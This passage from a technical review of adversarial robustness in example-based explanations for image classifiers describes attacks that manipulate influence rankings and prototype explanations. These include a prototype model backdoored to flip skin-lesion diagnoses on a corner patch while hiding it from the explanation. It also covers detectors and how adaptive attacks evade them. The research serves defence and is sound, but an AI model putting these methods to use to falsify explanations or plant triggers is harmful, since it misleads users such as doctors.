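The argument is less convincing for a deep network trained end to end. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, explain that the loss of such a network has many minima, and that a small change in the data can lead training to a different minimum. Influence functions use only local gradients, so they can't predict such a shift. A new ranking might then come from errors in the influence estimates as well as from a change in the network's behaviour.

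For representation neighbours, the fault can lie in the choice of distance rather than in the search. In the two-unit example above, the model's output stayed the same, but the nearest record changed because Euclidean distance counts the second unit as much as the first, even though the second has no effect on the label. Kenny and Keane's method compares contributions to the output, so it would have ignored the second unit and found A and B equally close before and after the perturbation.

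Even where the objection succeeds, the problem remains for the user. A doctor who looks at five similar scans wants to know whether they are good evidence for the diagnosis. If, after an invisible change to the patient's scan, the doctor would have seen five others with the same diagnosis, the choice of these five carries less information than it seems to, whether the network or the method is the source of the instability.

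Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) take the objection further in *Rethinking Robustness* and propose a different way to measure stability. They argue that two inputs can look alike to a person without being alike to the model, and that a test of an explanation method shouldn't penalise the method for the model's instability. In one demonstration, adding uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel caused the model to misclassify about half of the altered copies of an image, rising to 85% at 0.06.

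They therefore count x′ as similar to x only if

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ τ  and  ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ρ

where F is the model's score for the predicted class before it becomes a probability, and τ and ρ are chosen limits. The measure of stability is the average change in the explanation over such inputs. To find them, the researchers train a small image generator for each input, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

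They compared well-trained and badly trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. Their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both kinds of network. On CIFAR-10, an older measure ranked the integrated gradients method last for the well-trained network but fourth most stable for the badly trained one. This supports the claim that the new measure separates the effect of the method from that of the network. However, all the methods produced feature scores such as heat maps, so the result may not apply to explanations that use training examples.

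The proposal is no reason to dismiss the attacks in this section. An attacked image that keeps its label may also keep a similar score, and it would then still count as similar to the original. The measure is also an average that a few successful attacks would barely change, which makes it useful for comparing explanation methods but a poor test of whether an attacker can manipulate one.

### Tampering with the model

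An attacker who controls training can change the examples without altering the user's input. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies a dishonest model trainer who wants to push chosen records to the top of an influence ranking. The trainer replaces the model's parameters with nearby ones that raise the target record's influence above that of every record ahead of it, but does not tamper with the training data or the influence calculation.

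They used linear classifiers on representations from a ResNet-50 network and tried to move each of 50 randomly chosen records to first place.

| Dataset | Honest accuracy | Success with an accuracy loss of at most 3% | Success with no limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94% |
| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% |

Simply giving the target record more weight in training never moved it to first place. The easiest targets were records that already ranked very high or very low, because their influence was most sensitive to the parameters. Yadav and colleagues also prove that in some datasets, no logistic regression model can put a particular record near the top.

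This study ranks records by their total influence over a whole test set, as a buyer of data might do to set prices. It shows that the most influential records can differ greatly between models with similar accuracy. It doesn't show how often a trainer could control the examples for a single input.

A simpler attack keeps every predicted label the same. The trainer multiplies all the weights of a logistic regression model by a positive constant. This can't move an input across the decision boundary, but it changes the influences, because they depend on the probability the model assigns to the wrong label for each record.

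Suppose the model gives record A a score of 1 in favour of its correct label and record B a score of 3. The probabilities of the wrong label are 0.269 and 0.047. If B's features are otherwise ten times as relevant to the input, B ranks first, with 0.47 against 0.27. Tripling the weights raises the scores to 3 and 9 and cuts the probabilities to 0.047 and 0.00012. Now A ranks first, with 0.047 against 0.0012. (This leaves out the change in H, which also affects the ranking.)

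Yadav and colleagues used this attack against a procedure that reweights training data by influence to make a model fairer. The resulting models had similar accuracy, but the gap in favourable predictions between groups was up to 16 percentage points larger than without the attack.

Prototype models allow a more obvious kind of tampering. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) altered ProtoViT, which identifies bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes. They replaced each prototype with the part of a car photograph that had the most similar representation, then adjusted the last layer. The best version identified 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% for the original, while explaining its predictions with pictures of cars. In one explanation, the strongest evidence was the similarity between a bird's eye and a car's headlight. The smallest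 model's accuracy fell further, from 84.5% to 77.8%.

The predicted label can also change while the explanation stays almost the same. Baniecki and Biecek trained a prototype model on skin lesions to switch between "benign" and "malignant" whenever a small patch appeared in a corner of the image. They also trained it to keep its internal representation of the image close to the original, so that the explanation wouldn't point to the patch. On the strongest network, the patch changed 91.0% of the predicted labels, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

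### Tampering with the training data

People who supply training data may have a financial reason to make their records look important. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies a payment scheme in which the 100 most influential training records for each validation input earn a fixed payment. A system could show users the top of the same list as an explanation, so an attack on the payments is also an attack on the examples.

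The attacker is allowed to make only small changes to real records and can't see the other suppliers' data. In the shadow attack, the attacker trains substitute models on similar data and adjusts the records to raise their influence on those models. This multiplied the attacker's share of the payments by between two and almost five.

The outlier attack needs less knowledge. The attacker queries the current version of the model and alters each record, without changing its label, until the model has little confidence in the correct label. When the developer trains the next version, these records tend to have large loss gradients, and many attribution methods give high scores to records with large gradients. Hanawa and colleagues found this bias in influence functions.

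Wang and colleagues tested the outlier attack against three attribution methods. Data Shapley scores a record by how much it improves the model when added to different subsets of the data. TRAK is similar to influence functions but faster for large networks. In most of the image tests, the attacker supplied 100 of the 11,000 records.

| Data and model | Attribution method | Share before | Share after | After ÷ before | Share with random noise |
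|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Influence function | 0.98% | 6.31% | 644% | 0.97% |
| Digits, small neural network | Data Shapley | 1.12% | 2.18% | 195% | not given |
| MNIST, convolutional network | TRAK | 1.12% | 6.68% | 596% | 1.17% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.95% | 1.76% | 185% | 1.25% |
| Shakespeare, NanoGPT | TRAK | 0.35% | 0.92% | 263% | not given |

Wang and colleagues describe these results as inflation of 185% to 643%, but those figures give the new share as a percentage of the old one. Payments rose to between 1.85 and 6.4 times their original level, an increase of 85% to 544%. In the weakest result, on CIFAR-10, random changes alone raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25%, more than a third of the total rise.

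In the first row, the attacker's records filled an average of about six of the 100 places, up from about one. The number rose for 98% of the validation images. The study doesn't report where in the 100 the new records appeared, so it's unclear whether a user who sees only the top five would notice the change.

Later work makes weaker assumptions. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) considers data sellers who don't know which valuation method the buyer uses. A record's memorisation score is the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on it, minus the probability without it. If these are 95% and 30%, the score is 0.65. The attack raises the score by treating an image as a matrix and replacing it with its pseudoinverse, a generalised form of the matrix inverse. The new image needn't resemble the old one, so models rarely label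 it correctly unless they have trained on it. Although memorisation scores can be used to set prices, they don't depend on the input being explained, so they can't be used to select examples for it.

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) applies the attack to federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without sharing their data. One participant adds a few synthetic records from classes missing in its own data. It tunes these records so that its updates have a normal size and point in the same direction as the shared model's recent progress. The participant's measured contribution rises, most of the others' shares fall, and the shared model's accuracy stays within its normal range. Because the scores belong to whole participants, the attack changes who gets credit but not which records a user sees.

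Li and colleagues examine how much of a ranking they can prove to be stable. They check whether any small shift in the training data could reverse the order of a pair of training records. For TRAK on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the ordinary Euclidean analysis could not guarantee the order of any pair. TRAK multiplies by the inverse of a matrix describing how much the features vary, so a feature direction with a variance of 0.0001 gets 10,000 times the weight of one with a variance of 1. A tiny shift in a direction where the data hardly vary can therefore have a large effect on the scores.

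When they measured the size of a shift in a way that takes these variances into account, they could guarantee that the order was stable for 68.7% of the pairs. Part of the gain comes from the new definition of "small", which counts a shift along a low-variance direction as large. An attacker doesn't have to keep shifts small in this sense. The 0% doesn't show that anyone can reverse the orders, because an order may be stable even if they couldn't prove it.

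## Can disagreement between neighbours reveal an attack?

Disagreement between neighbours can reveal many attacks, but mainly those where the attacker hasn't tried to hide the disagreement. Two ways of choosing similar records should usually agree on clean inputs, so a mismatch can warn that an attack has changed one set of records more than the other. This works only if mismatches are rare on clean inputs and an attacker can't easily restore the agreement.

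### The credibility score

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which searches for neighbours at every layer, gives each prediction a credibility score between 0 and 1. The score is low when an input's neighbours disagree about its label more than is usual. Papernot and McDaniel calculate it as follows:

1. Set aside a calibration set of labelled records that the network did not train on. They used 750 for handwritten digits.
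2. For each calibration record, count the neighbours, across all layers, whose label differs from the record's own.
3. For a new input x and each possible label j, count the neighbours whose label is not j. Call this count α(x, j).
4. Find the fraction of calibration records whose count is at least α(x, j). This fraction is the p-value of label j.
5. Predict the label with the largest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility.

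Suppose again that each input to a network has 300 neighbours across four layers. If 298 of one image's neighbours are sixes, the count of neighbours with a different label is 2 for the label "6". If 300 of the 750 calibration images have a count of 2 or more, the p-value is 300/750 = 0.4. The other labels have counts near 300 and p-values near zero, so the tool predicts "6" with a credibility of 0.4.

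In the earlier example of an attacked image, 160 of the 300 neighbours had the true label and 140 did not. If only 15 of the 750 calibration images have a count of 140 or more, the credibility is 15/750 = 0.02. The tool still predicts the right label, but the low credibility means that the training data give that label unusually weak support.

An input can have low credibility without having been attacked. When Papernot and McDaniel gave their digit classifier images of letters, which belong to none of its classes, the average credibility was 6%. It was 9% for digits rotated by 45 degrees. Low credibility is therefore a sign of unfamiliar inputs in general, and a user would need other evidence to tell an attack from a crooked scan.

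Using the score as an alarm requires a threshold. Sitawarin and Wagner tested a threshold of 0.1 on MNIST, and rejecting every image below it reduced accuracy on clean images from 98.83% to 91.15%. A loss of about this size follows from the score's definition. An image scores below 0.1 when its neighbours disagree more than those of about 90% of the calibration images, and this will be true of up to about a tenth of clean images.

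The threshold also missed many attacks. Credibility was above 0.1 for 28% of the adversarial images with an L∞ budget of 0.2, and for 43% with a budget of 0.3. Sitawarin and Wagner had not designed their attack to raise credibility, so an attack that did target it would probably evade the threshold more often. When they allowed a larger L2 change, the average credibility of the successful adversarial images rose from 0.05 to 0.38, compared with 0.66 for clean images.

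A follow-up study gives some support to the score. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) developed a stronger attack and measured how much it had to change an MNIST image to reach a given credibility.

| Requirement for the attacked image | Mean L2 change |
|---|---|
| Wrong label, any credibility | 1.75 |
| Wrong label, credibility of at least 0.275 | 3.39 |
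| Wrong label, credibility of 1 | 4.03 |

The changes needed for the higher scores were clearly visible and made the digit look more like the wrong class. A threshold might therefore force an attacker to make visible changes, at least for handwritten digits, though Sitawarin and Wagner warn that a better attack could still succeed with smaller changes. The table also shows that nearly all the neighbours of a clean digit usually have the same label. An image with about 98% of its neighbours sharing a label had a credibility of only 0.275, so most calibration images must have had even fewer neighbours with a different label.

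The same credibility threshold would reject more clean images on harder datasets, such as house numbers and traffic signs, than on MNIST, where fewer clean images have low credibility.

### Comparing influential records with neighbours

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, measure a training record's relevance in two ways, by its influence on the prediction and by its closeness to the image in the last hidden layer. They found that for a clean image, the records with the most helpful influence also tend to be close to the image. For an adversarial image, the most helpful records and the nearest neighbours match much less well.

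Their detector first uses influence functions to find the most helpful and most harmful training records for the predicted label, between 30 and 500 of each. It then finds each record's distance from the input in the network's representation and its rank among the input's neighbours. A logistic regression model, trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, uses these distances and ranks to decide whether the input is adversarial.

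Cohen and colleagues tested the detector on a ResNet-34 network and reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means perfect separation.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 99.96% | 99.96% | 100.00% |
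| JSMA (changes a few pixels) | 99.50% | 97.50% | 99.76% |
| DeepFool (heads for the nearest class boundary) | 99.32% | 77.17% | 99.06% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.50% | 96.51% | 99.59% |
| PGD (many small steps) | 98.31% | 96.60% | 96.18% |
| EAD (also limits the sum of absolute changes) | 95.09% | 74.86% | 97.40% |

The weak results are for DeepFool and EAD on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Both attacks can succeed with very small changes to an image. The network also labelled only 68% of clean CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 92% on CIFAR-10, so the neighbours it finds may be less orderly even without an attack. Against EAD on CIFAR-100, a simpler detector built from the p-values of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors did slightly better, at 78.42%.

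Cohen and colleagues also tested which measurements the detector needs. The next table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10 when the detector used only the last hidden layer.

| Attack | Ranks of helpful records | Distances to helpful records | All measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 64.85% | 84.19% | 87.75% |
| JSMA | 85.27% | 97.41% | 97.67% |
| DeepFool | 98.27% | 99.79% | 99.82% |
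| Carlini-Wagner | 81.91% | 97.27% | 99.05% |

The ranks most directly measure whether the helpful records are also near neighbours, but the distances contribute most to detection. A detector could therefore succeed largely because an attacked image lies unusually far from its helpful records, even when the order of its neighbours provides little evidence of the attack. This matters for explanation tools because a user who sees five training images usually sees their order but not how far each one is from the input.

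High scores also depend on knowing the attack in advance. When Cohen and colleagues trained the detector only on images from the fast gradient sign method, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.32% to 79.84% against DeepFool and from 95.09% to 70.02% against EAD. That detector used every layer. A version that used only the last hidden layer generalised better, scoring 97.98% against DeepFool and 86.95% against EAD.

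The amount of computation is a serious obstacle, because the detector needs the influence of every training record on every new input. Training it with 49,000 training images and 1,000 validation images takes up to 49 million influence calculations for the clean images alone, and about as many again for each attack. To save time at the test stage, Cohen and colleagues calculated influence for only 10,000 randomly chosen training images. They say that the method must become much faster before anyone can deploy it.

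Long retraining times have also limited later comparisons. Wang, Li and colleagues reused the original settings for this reason in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023), and they give no result for Cohen's detector against AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. Their own detector treats the activations of successive layers like the words of a sentence and learns which sequences indicate an attack, without using neighbours. On CIFAR-100 it reached an AUC of 94.39% against the EAD attack, which suggests that comparing neighbours may not be the best way to use the information in a network's layers.

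### Did the adaptive test try hard enough?

In those results, the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Cohen and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the method and has the training data but doesn't know the detector's parameters. On 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, the detector's accuracy fell only from 91.95% to 90.81%, and they concluded that it was robust.

The test doesn't justify that conclusion, because the attack did not directly target the agreement the detector checks. It was designed to keep the altered image close to the records that had been most helpful for the original image, but the detector compares the altered image with the records most helpful for its new label. The attack also targeted only the last hidden layer and only distances to helpful records, leaving out their ranks and the harmful records.

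The other datasets make the result harder to interpret. On CIFAR-100, the detector's accuracy rose from 85.42% to 91.15% under the adaptive attack, which suggests that the attack was badly aimed. On SVHN, accuracy fell from 94.65% to 75.21%, but the adaptive attack changed only 46% of the predicted labels, compared with 96% for the ordinary version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the detector was therefore tested on only the hardest cases.

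A stronger test would alter the image so that its own helpful records and neighbours agree with each other while the model still gives it the wrong label. Nobody seems to have published such a test of this detector, but stronger adaptive attacks on related detectors have been much more damaging.

### Neighbourhood graphs and newer detectors

A list of neighbours doesn't show how the neighbours relate to one another. Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues add this information in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* by building a graph around each input. The graph contains the input's neighbours in the last hidden layer and some of those neighbours' own neighbours, all drawn from a reference set of clean and adversarial images. Links join images whose representations are close enough, and a second neural network learns to distinguish the graphs of clean inputs from those of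 attacked ones.

The graph detector is also weaker against unfamiliar attacks. On CIFAR-10, its AUC against AutoAttack was 84.03% after training on that attack but 58.47% after training on the Carlini-Wagner attack. Its AUC was still 84.38% against an attacker who knew the method and tried to move each image away from the adversarial records in the reference set. That attacker didn't have the second network's parameters, so this test was also limited. Checking one image took about 1.5 seconds.

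*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022) presents a detector called BEYOND, which doesn't need to search the training data. It makes several altered copies of the input and treats them as neighbours. If the copies receive different labels, or their representations are too far from the input's, the detector flags the input. The representations come from a separate network trained without labels.

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) look for disagreement between the layers of a single network. They observed that an attack often sharply magnifies the change in the representation at only one or a few layers. Their detector reconstructs earlier representations from the last one and treats large errors concentrated in a few layers as a sign of attack. It also checks whether the output is unusually sensitive to mild changes in the image. Against attackers who didn't know about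 it, the detector reached an AUC of 99.99% for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.16% for BEYOND.

Yun and colleagues then tested both detectors against an attacker with full knowledge of them. They set each detector to reject 5% of clean images. The table shows the share of correctly classified images for which the attack failed, either because the label stayed correct or because the detector caught the change.

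| Detector | Budget 0.01 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | 88.38% | 13.80% |
| Yun and colleagues | 75.40% | 33.70% |

Four older detectors stopped none of the attacks at the larger budget. A different attack, designed to change the label and lower the warning score at the same time, reduced the figure for Yun and colleagues' detector to between 20.72% and 23.39%. An AUC close to 100% against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector is therefore a poor guide to how well it works against one who does.

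The detector did much better when the classifier it protected had been trained on adversarial images, stopping at least 93.32% of these attacks. Some of that protection probably came from the classifier. Yun and colleagues also say that attacks with better optimisation or more attempts have not yet been tried.

Harmless changes in the data can also cause false alarms. A threshold that Yun and colleagues set to reject 5% of clean images rejected 5.58% of a fresh sample from the same source, but it could reject too many when the kind of image changed. Resetting the threshold on representative new images brought the rate back to 4.50–5.36%. The credibility score depends on its calibration set in the same way. If a hospital buys a new scanner but keeps its old calibration scans, many ordinary new scans may look suspicious.

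Replacing the model causes a similar problem, because a new network has different representations. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts an existing detector to a new network instead of training one from scratch. The detector's graph links layers of one network, not neighbouring training records. The paper tests the method on three image collections, using attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. Overall, the adapted detector had a higher AUC than one trained from scratch, although training from scratch remained competitive when data were very scarce.

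### Comparing raw neighbours with representation neighbours

A simpler check would compare the raw neighbours with the representation neighbours. For example, a panda photograph would look suspicious if its raw neighbours were pandas but its last-layer neighbours were gibbons. No published study seems to have measured how well this check detects attacks, but existing results on clean images allow a rough estimate.

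Yadav and Chaudhuri's first-layer results can approximate those for neighbours in raw pixel space, since the first layer is only one step from the pixels. The nearest first-layer neighbour had a different label from the network's prediction for 3.8% of clean MNIST images and 67.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images. An alarm based on this mismatch would therefore go off for about two-thirds of CIFAR-10 images that had not been attacked.

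Even if the check caught every attack, an alarm would be only about 1.5 times (1/0.672) as likely for an attacked image as for a clean one on CIFAR-10, and about 26 times as likely on MNIST. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, the check would produce about 671 false alarms for each real attack on CIFAR-10 and 38 on MNIST.

Comparing the records instead of their labels wouldn't solve the problem. The nearest neighbour's label matched the prediction for 88.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images at the last layer, but for only 32.8% at the first layer. The two searches must therefore have returned different records for at least 55.3% of the images, even without an attack.

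In detectors that combine several layers, early layers can add a lot of disagreement that has nothing to do with an attack. Cohen and colleagues report that Deep k-Nearest Neighbors detected attacks very poorly when they used all layers, so they used only the last hidden layer and got an AUC of 86.83% against PGD on CIFAR-10. Abusnaina and colleagues searched throughout the network and measured 51.18%, barely better than guessing. Their detector did better on ImageNet, at 78.00%. The two studies also used different networks and numbers of neighbours, so the layers may not explain the whole difference on CIFAR-10.

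The check is more promising for handwritten digits, where a vote among neighbours in raw pixel space is already accurate. In Sitawarin and Wagner's first study, this vote labelled 95.74% of clean images correctly and the network 99.24%. The two therefore disagree on between 3.5% of clean images (the difference between their accuracies) and 5.0% (the sum of their error rates).

To avoid the alarm, an attacker would have to fool the pixel search as well as the network. In the 2020 study, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed the network's label with a mean L2 change of 1.40, while Sitawarin and Wagner's new attack needed a mean change of 2.19 to alter the label chosen by the five nearest neighbours in raw pixels. The older attack on the same pixel search needed a mean change of 3.32 and still failed on 3% of the images. The check would therefore make an attack harder, but by less than the earlier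 results suggested.

An attacker might not need to change a photograph's raw neighbours to evade the check. If a clean photograph of a frog already has a truck as its nearest raw neighbour, changing the network's prediction to "truck" would make the prediction match the neighbour. The check would raise a false alarm on the clean photograph and miss the attack.

A tool could reduce false alarms by using the check only when an input's raw neighbours nearly all have the same label. A mismatch would then be more informative, for example when the training set contains near copies of the input. On varied photographs, however, this rule would probably leave most inputs unchecked.

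Any check that compares only labels will also miss attacks that replace the displayed examples with others from the same class. If an attacker swaps one set of benign scans for another, the neighbours' labels still match the prediction, and the credibility score may not change. The detector from Cohen and colleagues uses individual records and might detect such a swap, but they tested it only on attacks meant to change the prediction.

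## What makes example explanations more stable, and at what cost?

Training the encoder on adversarial inputs has the strongest evidence of any remedy. It makes an input's neighbours in representation space much harder to change, but usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Using more neighbours or removing ambiguous training records can make the examples' labels more stable, but mainly on simple data. A model that predicts directly from its neighbours gives more faithful explanations, but an attacker can still change those neighbours by attacking the encoder.

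### Training the encoder on adversarial inputs

Adversarial training repeats two steps. The developer searches for the small change to each training image that does the most damage, then adjusts the network so that it handles the altered image properly. For CLIP, there are several ways to define "properly". A method called TeCoA trains CLIP to match each altered photograph to the name of its class. Another, FARE, needs no labels. It trains a new encoder φ to minimise

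max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where φ₀ is the original encoder. The new encoder learns to give an altered image the representation that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. A nearest-neighbour tool should therefore return much the same examples as before for ordinary inputs.

Croce and colleagues tested whether this protects a nearest-neighbour search. They stored 500 ordinary, 500 suggestive and 500 pornographic images, and gave each new image the label of the closest stored one. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 and knew the encoder, but not the stored images. The table shows the share of new images that received the right label.

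| Encoder | Pornographic, unaltered | Pornographic, attacked | Ordinary, unaltered | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |
| DINO | 86.8% | 12.7% | 79.0% | 4.8% |
| DINO with FARE | 84.4% | 67.1% | 80.2% | 54.6% |

The robust encoders lost at most 2.4 percentage points on unaltered images. An attacker who knew the stored images might have done more damage. The test counted only the label of the nearest image, so an attack could have swapped one pornographic image for another without affecting the score.

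Robust encoders can also match human judgments of image similarity more closely. On the image triplets described earlier, one CLIP model made the same choice as people 85.1% of the time before FARE training and 91.1% after it. Under attack, the training raised the rate from 0.0% to 71.8%. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that mean nothing to people. If so, it could make example explanations more plausible as well as more stable.

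Example explanations remain faithful if the new encoder replaces the old one throughout the system, because the neighbours still reflect the model that makes the predictions. If the developer uses the new encoder only to find examples and keeps the old one for predictions, the stable examples describe a different model.

The loss of accuracy is larger when CLIP has to choose among many classes. CLIP classifies a photograph by finding the class caption with the closest representation, which is also a nearest-neighbour search, but over captions instead of training records. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods on 14 image collections in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. Their method, AdvFLYP, imitates CLIP's original training by matching a million altered web photographs to their captions instead of class names. The table gives average accuracy, with an attack budget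 of 1/255.

| Encoder | Unaltered | PGD attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.03% | 3.06% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 21.92% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.77% | 32.17% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 37.93% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP | 55.84% | 39.15% | 37.74% |

TGA-ZSR, which also trains the encoder to attend to the relevant parts of an image, looks robust against PGD but has almost no protection against AutoAttack. A developer who tested it only with PGD would have wrongly concluded that it was robust.

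The AdvFLYP figures include the effects of two penalties. One discourages differences between the representations of an altered image and its unaltered version. Used alone, it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 54.27% to 57.50% but barely affected accuracy under AutoAttack. The other keeps the match scores between images and captions steady and accounts for most of the extra robustness.

The protection weakens as perturbations get larger. AdvFLYP's accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 20.35% at 2/255 and 3.98% at 4/255, probably because Xing and colleagues trained it only against changes of 1/255. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports a method that improves average accuracy under attack by about 12% at 2/255 and 6.5% at 4/255, compared with methods that train on class labels. The method also loses less accuracy on unaltered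 images than they do.

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop on unusual images. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), FARE reduced average accuracy on 15 collections from 62.54% to 58.29%. Accuracy on photographs of pets hardly changed, but accuracy on satellite images fell from 40.99% to 21.99%. A hospital would therefore need to measure the loss on its own scans.

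### Using more neighbours or removing records

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved, in the result described earlier, that a larger training set makes a vote among a fixed number of neighbours easier to overturn. For example, suppose that 90% of scans of a certain kind are benign and 10% are malignant, and that a tool takes a vote among five neighbours. The chance that five given neighbours are all malignant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if the area around the input contains 300,000 separate groups of five, the chance that at least one group is entirely malignant is about 95%, and the attacker only has to move the input to that group. As the training set grows, the nearest such group is likely to be closer to the input.

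A larger vote removes this opportunity, because a large group of neighbours rarely has a very unusual mix of labels. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that the vote approaches the robustness of the best possible classifier, which always chooses the more probable label, if k grows at least in proportion to

√(d · n · log n)

where d is the number of features and n the number of training records. The vote still can't be robust where the more probable label itself changes within a short distance.

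They say this k is too large for practical use. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, the expression comes to about 41,000 neighbours, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. They leave open whether k has to be so large.

The result is of little help to a tool that shows five examples. The tool could take a vote among thousands of records and display the closest five, but only the vote would become more stable, and an attacker could replace the displayed examples as easily as before.

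Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri therefore propose a rule that uses a single neighbour but first prunes the training set:

1. Choose a distance r.
2. For each training record, take a vote among its nearest neighbours. In the experiments, the vote counted only if more than 95% of them agreed.
3. Mark the record as safe if its label matches the vote and every record within r gets the same result from its own vote.
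4. Keep all the safe records and as many others as possible, provided that no two records within r of each other have different labels.
5. Give a new input the label of the nearest remaining record.

Pruning helps by keeping records with different labels more than r apart. If the nearest remaining record is at distance a from the input, every remaining record with a different label is more than r − a away. By the half-gap bound given earlier, the nearest record's label can't change until the input has moved by at least r/2 − a. With r = 10, the input can move by 3 without changing that label if a = 2, but there is no guarantee if a = 5.

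Pruning therefore works best when training records lie close together. On a synthetic dataset with two features and on physical measurements of abalone, a shellfish, the pruned rule was more accurate than the ordinary one at every attack size when the attacker knew the classifier. On handwritten 1s and 7s, it was slightly less accurate under small attacks and more accurate under large ones.

In the measurements reported earlier, the nearest training image to a CIFAR-10 test photograph is about 0.475 away in L∞ on average. A guarantee at that distance would need an r above 0.95, when the largest possible distance is 1. To reach that, the developer would probably have to discard a large part of the training set, which would push the nearest remaining image further away.

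Pruning also removes borderline cases, which may be the ones a user most needs to see. If two almost identical scans have opposite diagnoses, pruning has to remove at least one of them. A doctor would then see more consistent examples and might not realise that the diagnosis was doubtful.

### Guaranteeing which records appear

A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a result, even one made by a future attack. For raw neighbours and Euclidean distance, a tool can calculate an exact certificate for the records it displays. It pairs each displayed record with each record left out, and uses the formula given earlier to find the input's distance to the plane halfway between them. The smallest of these distances is the size of the change needed to alter the displayed set.

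Suppose a tool displays records A and B, at distances 10 and 10.5 from the input, and leaves out C, at distance 11. If A and C are 8 apart, the input must change by 1.31 before C can replace A. If B and C are 4 apart, it must change by 1.34 before C can replace B, so A is easier to displace even though it is closer to the input. The tool will still display A and B after any change smaller than 1.31, whereas the simple bound, half the difference between B's and C's distances from the input, guarantees this only for changes smaller than 0.25.

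The exact calculation also shows that some changes leave the ranking unchanged. The corner pixel in the earlier example is black in every training image, so brightening it adds the same amount to every squared distance. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) mentions a more general argument by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, nearest-neighbour classifiers are naturally robust because adversarial examples exploit directions in which the data don't vary.

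Certifying the label chosen by a vote is much harder than certifying the displayed set, because an attacker may have to replace several neighbours to change the majority and can do so in many ways. With 50,000 records and k = 5, there are about 2.6 × 10²¹ possible sets of neighbours. Sitawarin and colleagues search these sets outward from the input, always crossing the closest boundary first. If the search finishes, it gives the exact size of the smallest change that flips the label. If it runs out of time, the distance covered is a lower limit on that size, and the smallest successful change found is an upper limit. Their faster version considers only some of the boundaries, so it can miss a closer one.

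For classifiers that vote among three, five or seven neighbours, their search found adversarial changes up to 25% smaller on average than those found by the next best attack. Earlier attacks had therefore made these classifiers look more robust than they were.

Exact calculation is practical when k = 1. Wang, Liu and colleagues calculated an average L2 change of 1.491 for MNIST labels, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 14 brightness levels.

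For representation neighbours, the tool can calculate the same certificate in representation space and divide it by the network's Lipschitz constant. LipSim, a similarity measure in Croce and colleagues' comparison, uses a network with a constant of 1. It was trained to imitate DreamSim, which combines three encoders and closely matches human judgements.

LipSim's guarantee comes with much lower accuracy. On unaltered image triplets, DreamSim matched people's choices 96.2% of the time, while the three versions of LipSim matched them 85.1% to 88.5%. In the search for pornographic images, DreamSim found the right label for 95.6% of unaltered images, compared with 65.8% for the most robust version of LipSim.

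LipSim also performed worse than adversarially trained encoders against actual attacks. With an L2 budget of 3, its most robust version was correct on 53.1% of the triplets, while a CLIP model trained with FARE, which has no certificate, was correct on 66.1%. A budget of 3 is enough to change every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by about two brightness levels.

A certificate proves only that the examples are stable, not that they are faithful to the model.

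### Predicting from the neighbours

Some developers change the model so that the examples determine the prediction. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a neural network as usual, discard its final layer, and give the last hidden layer's representations to a simpler model. The simpler model can be a nearest-neighbour vote, a decision tree or a set of clusters. They then explain each prediction with the training records that the simpler model used to make it.

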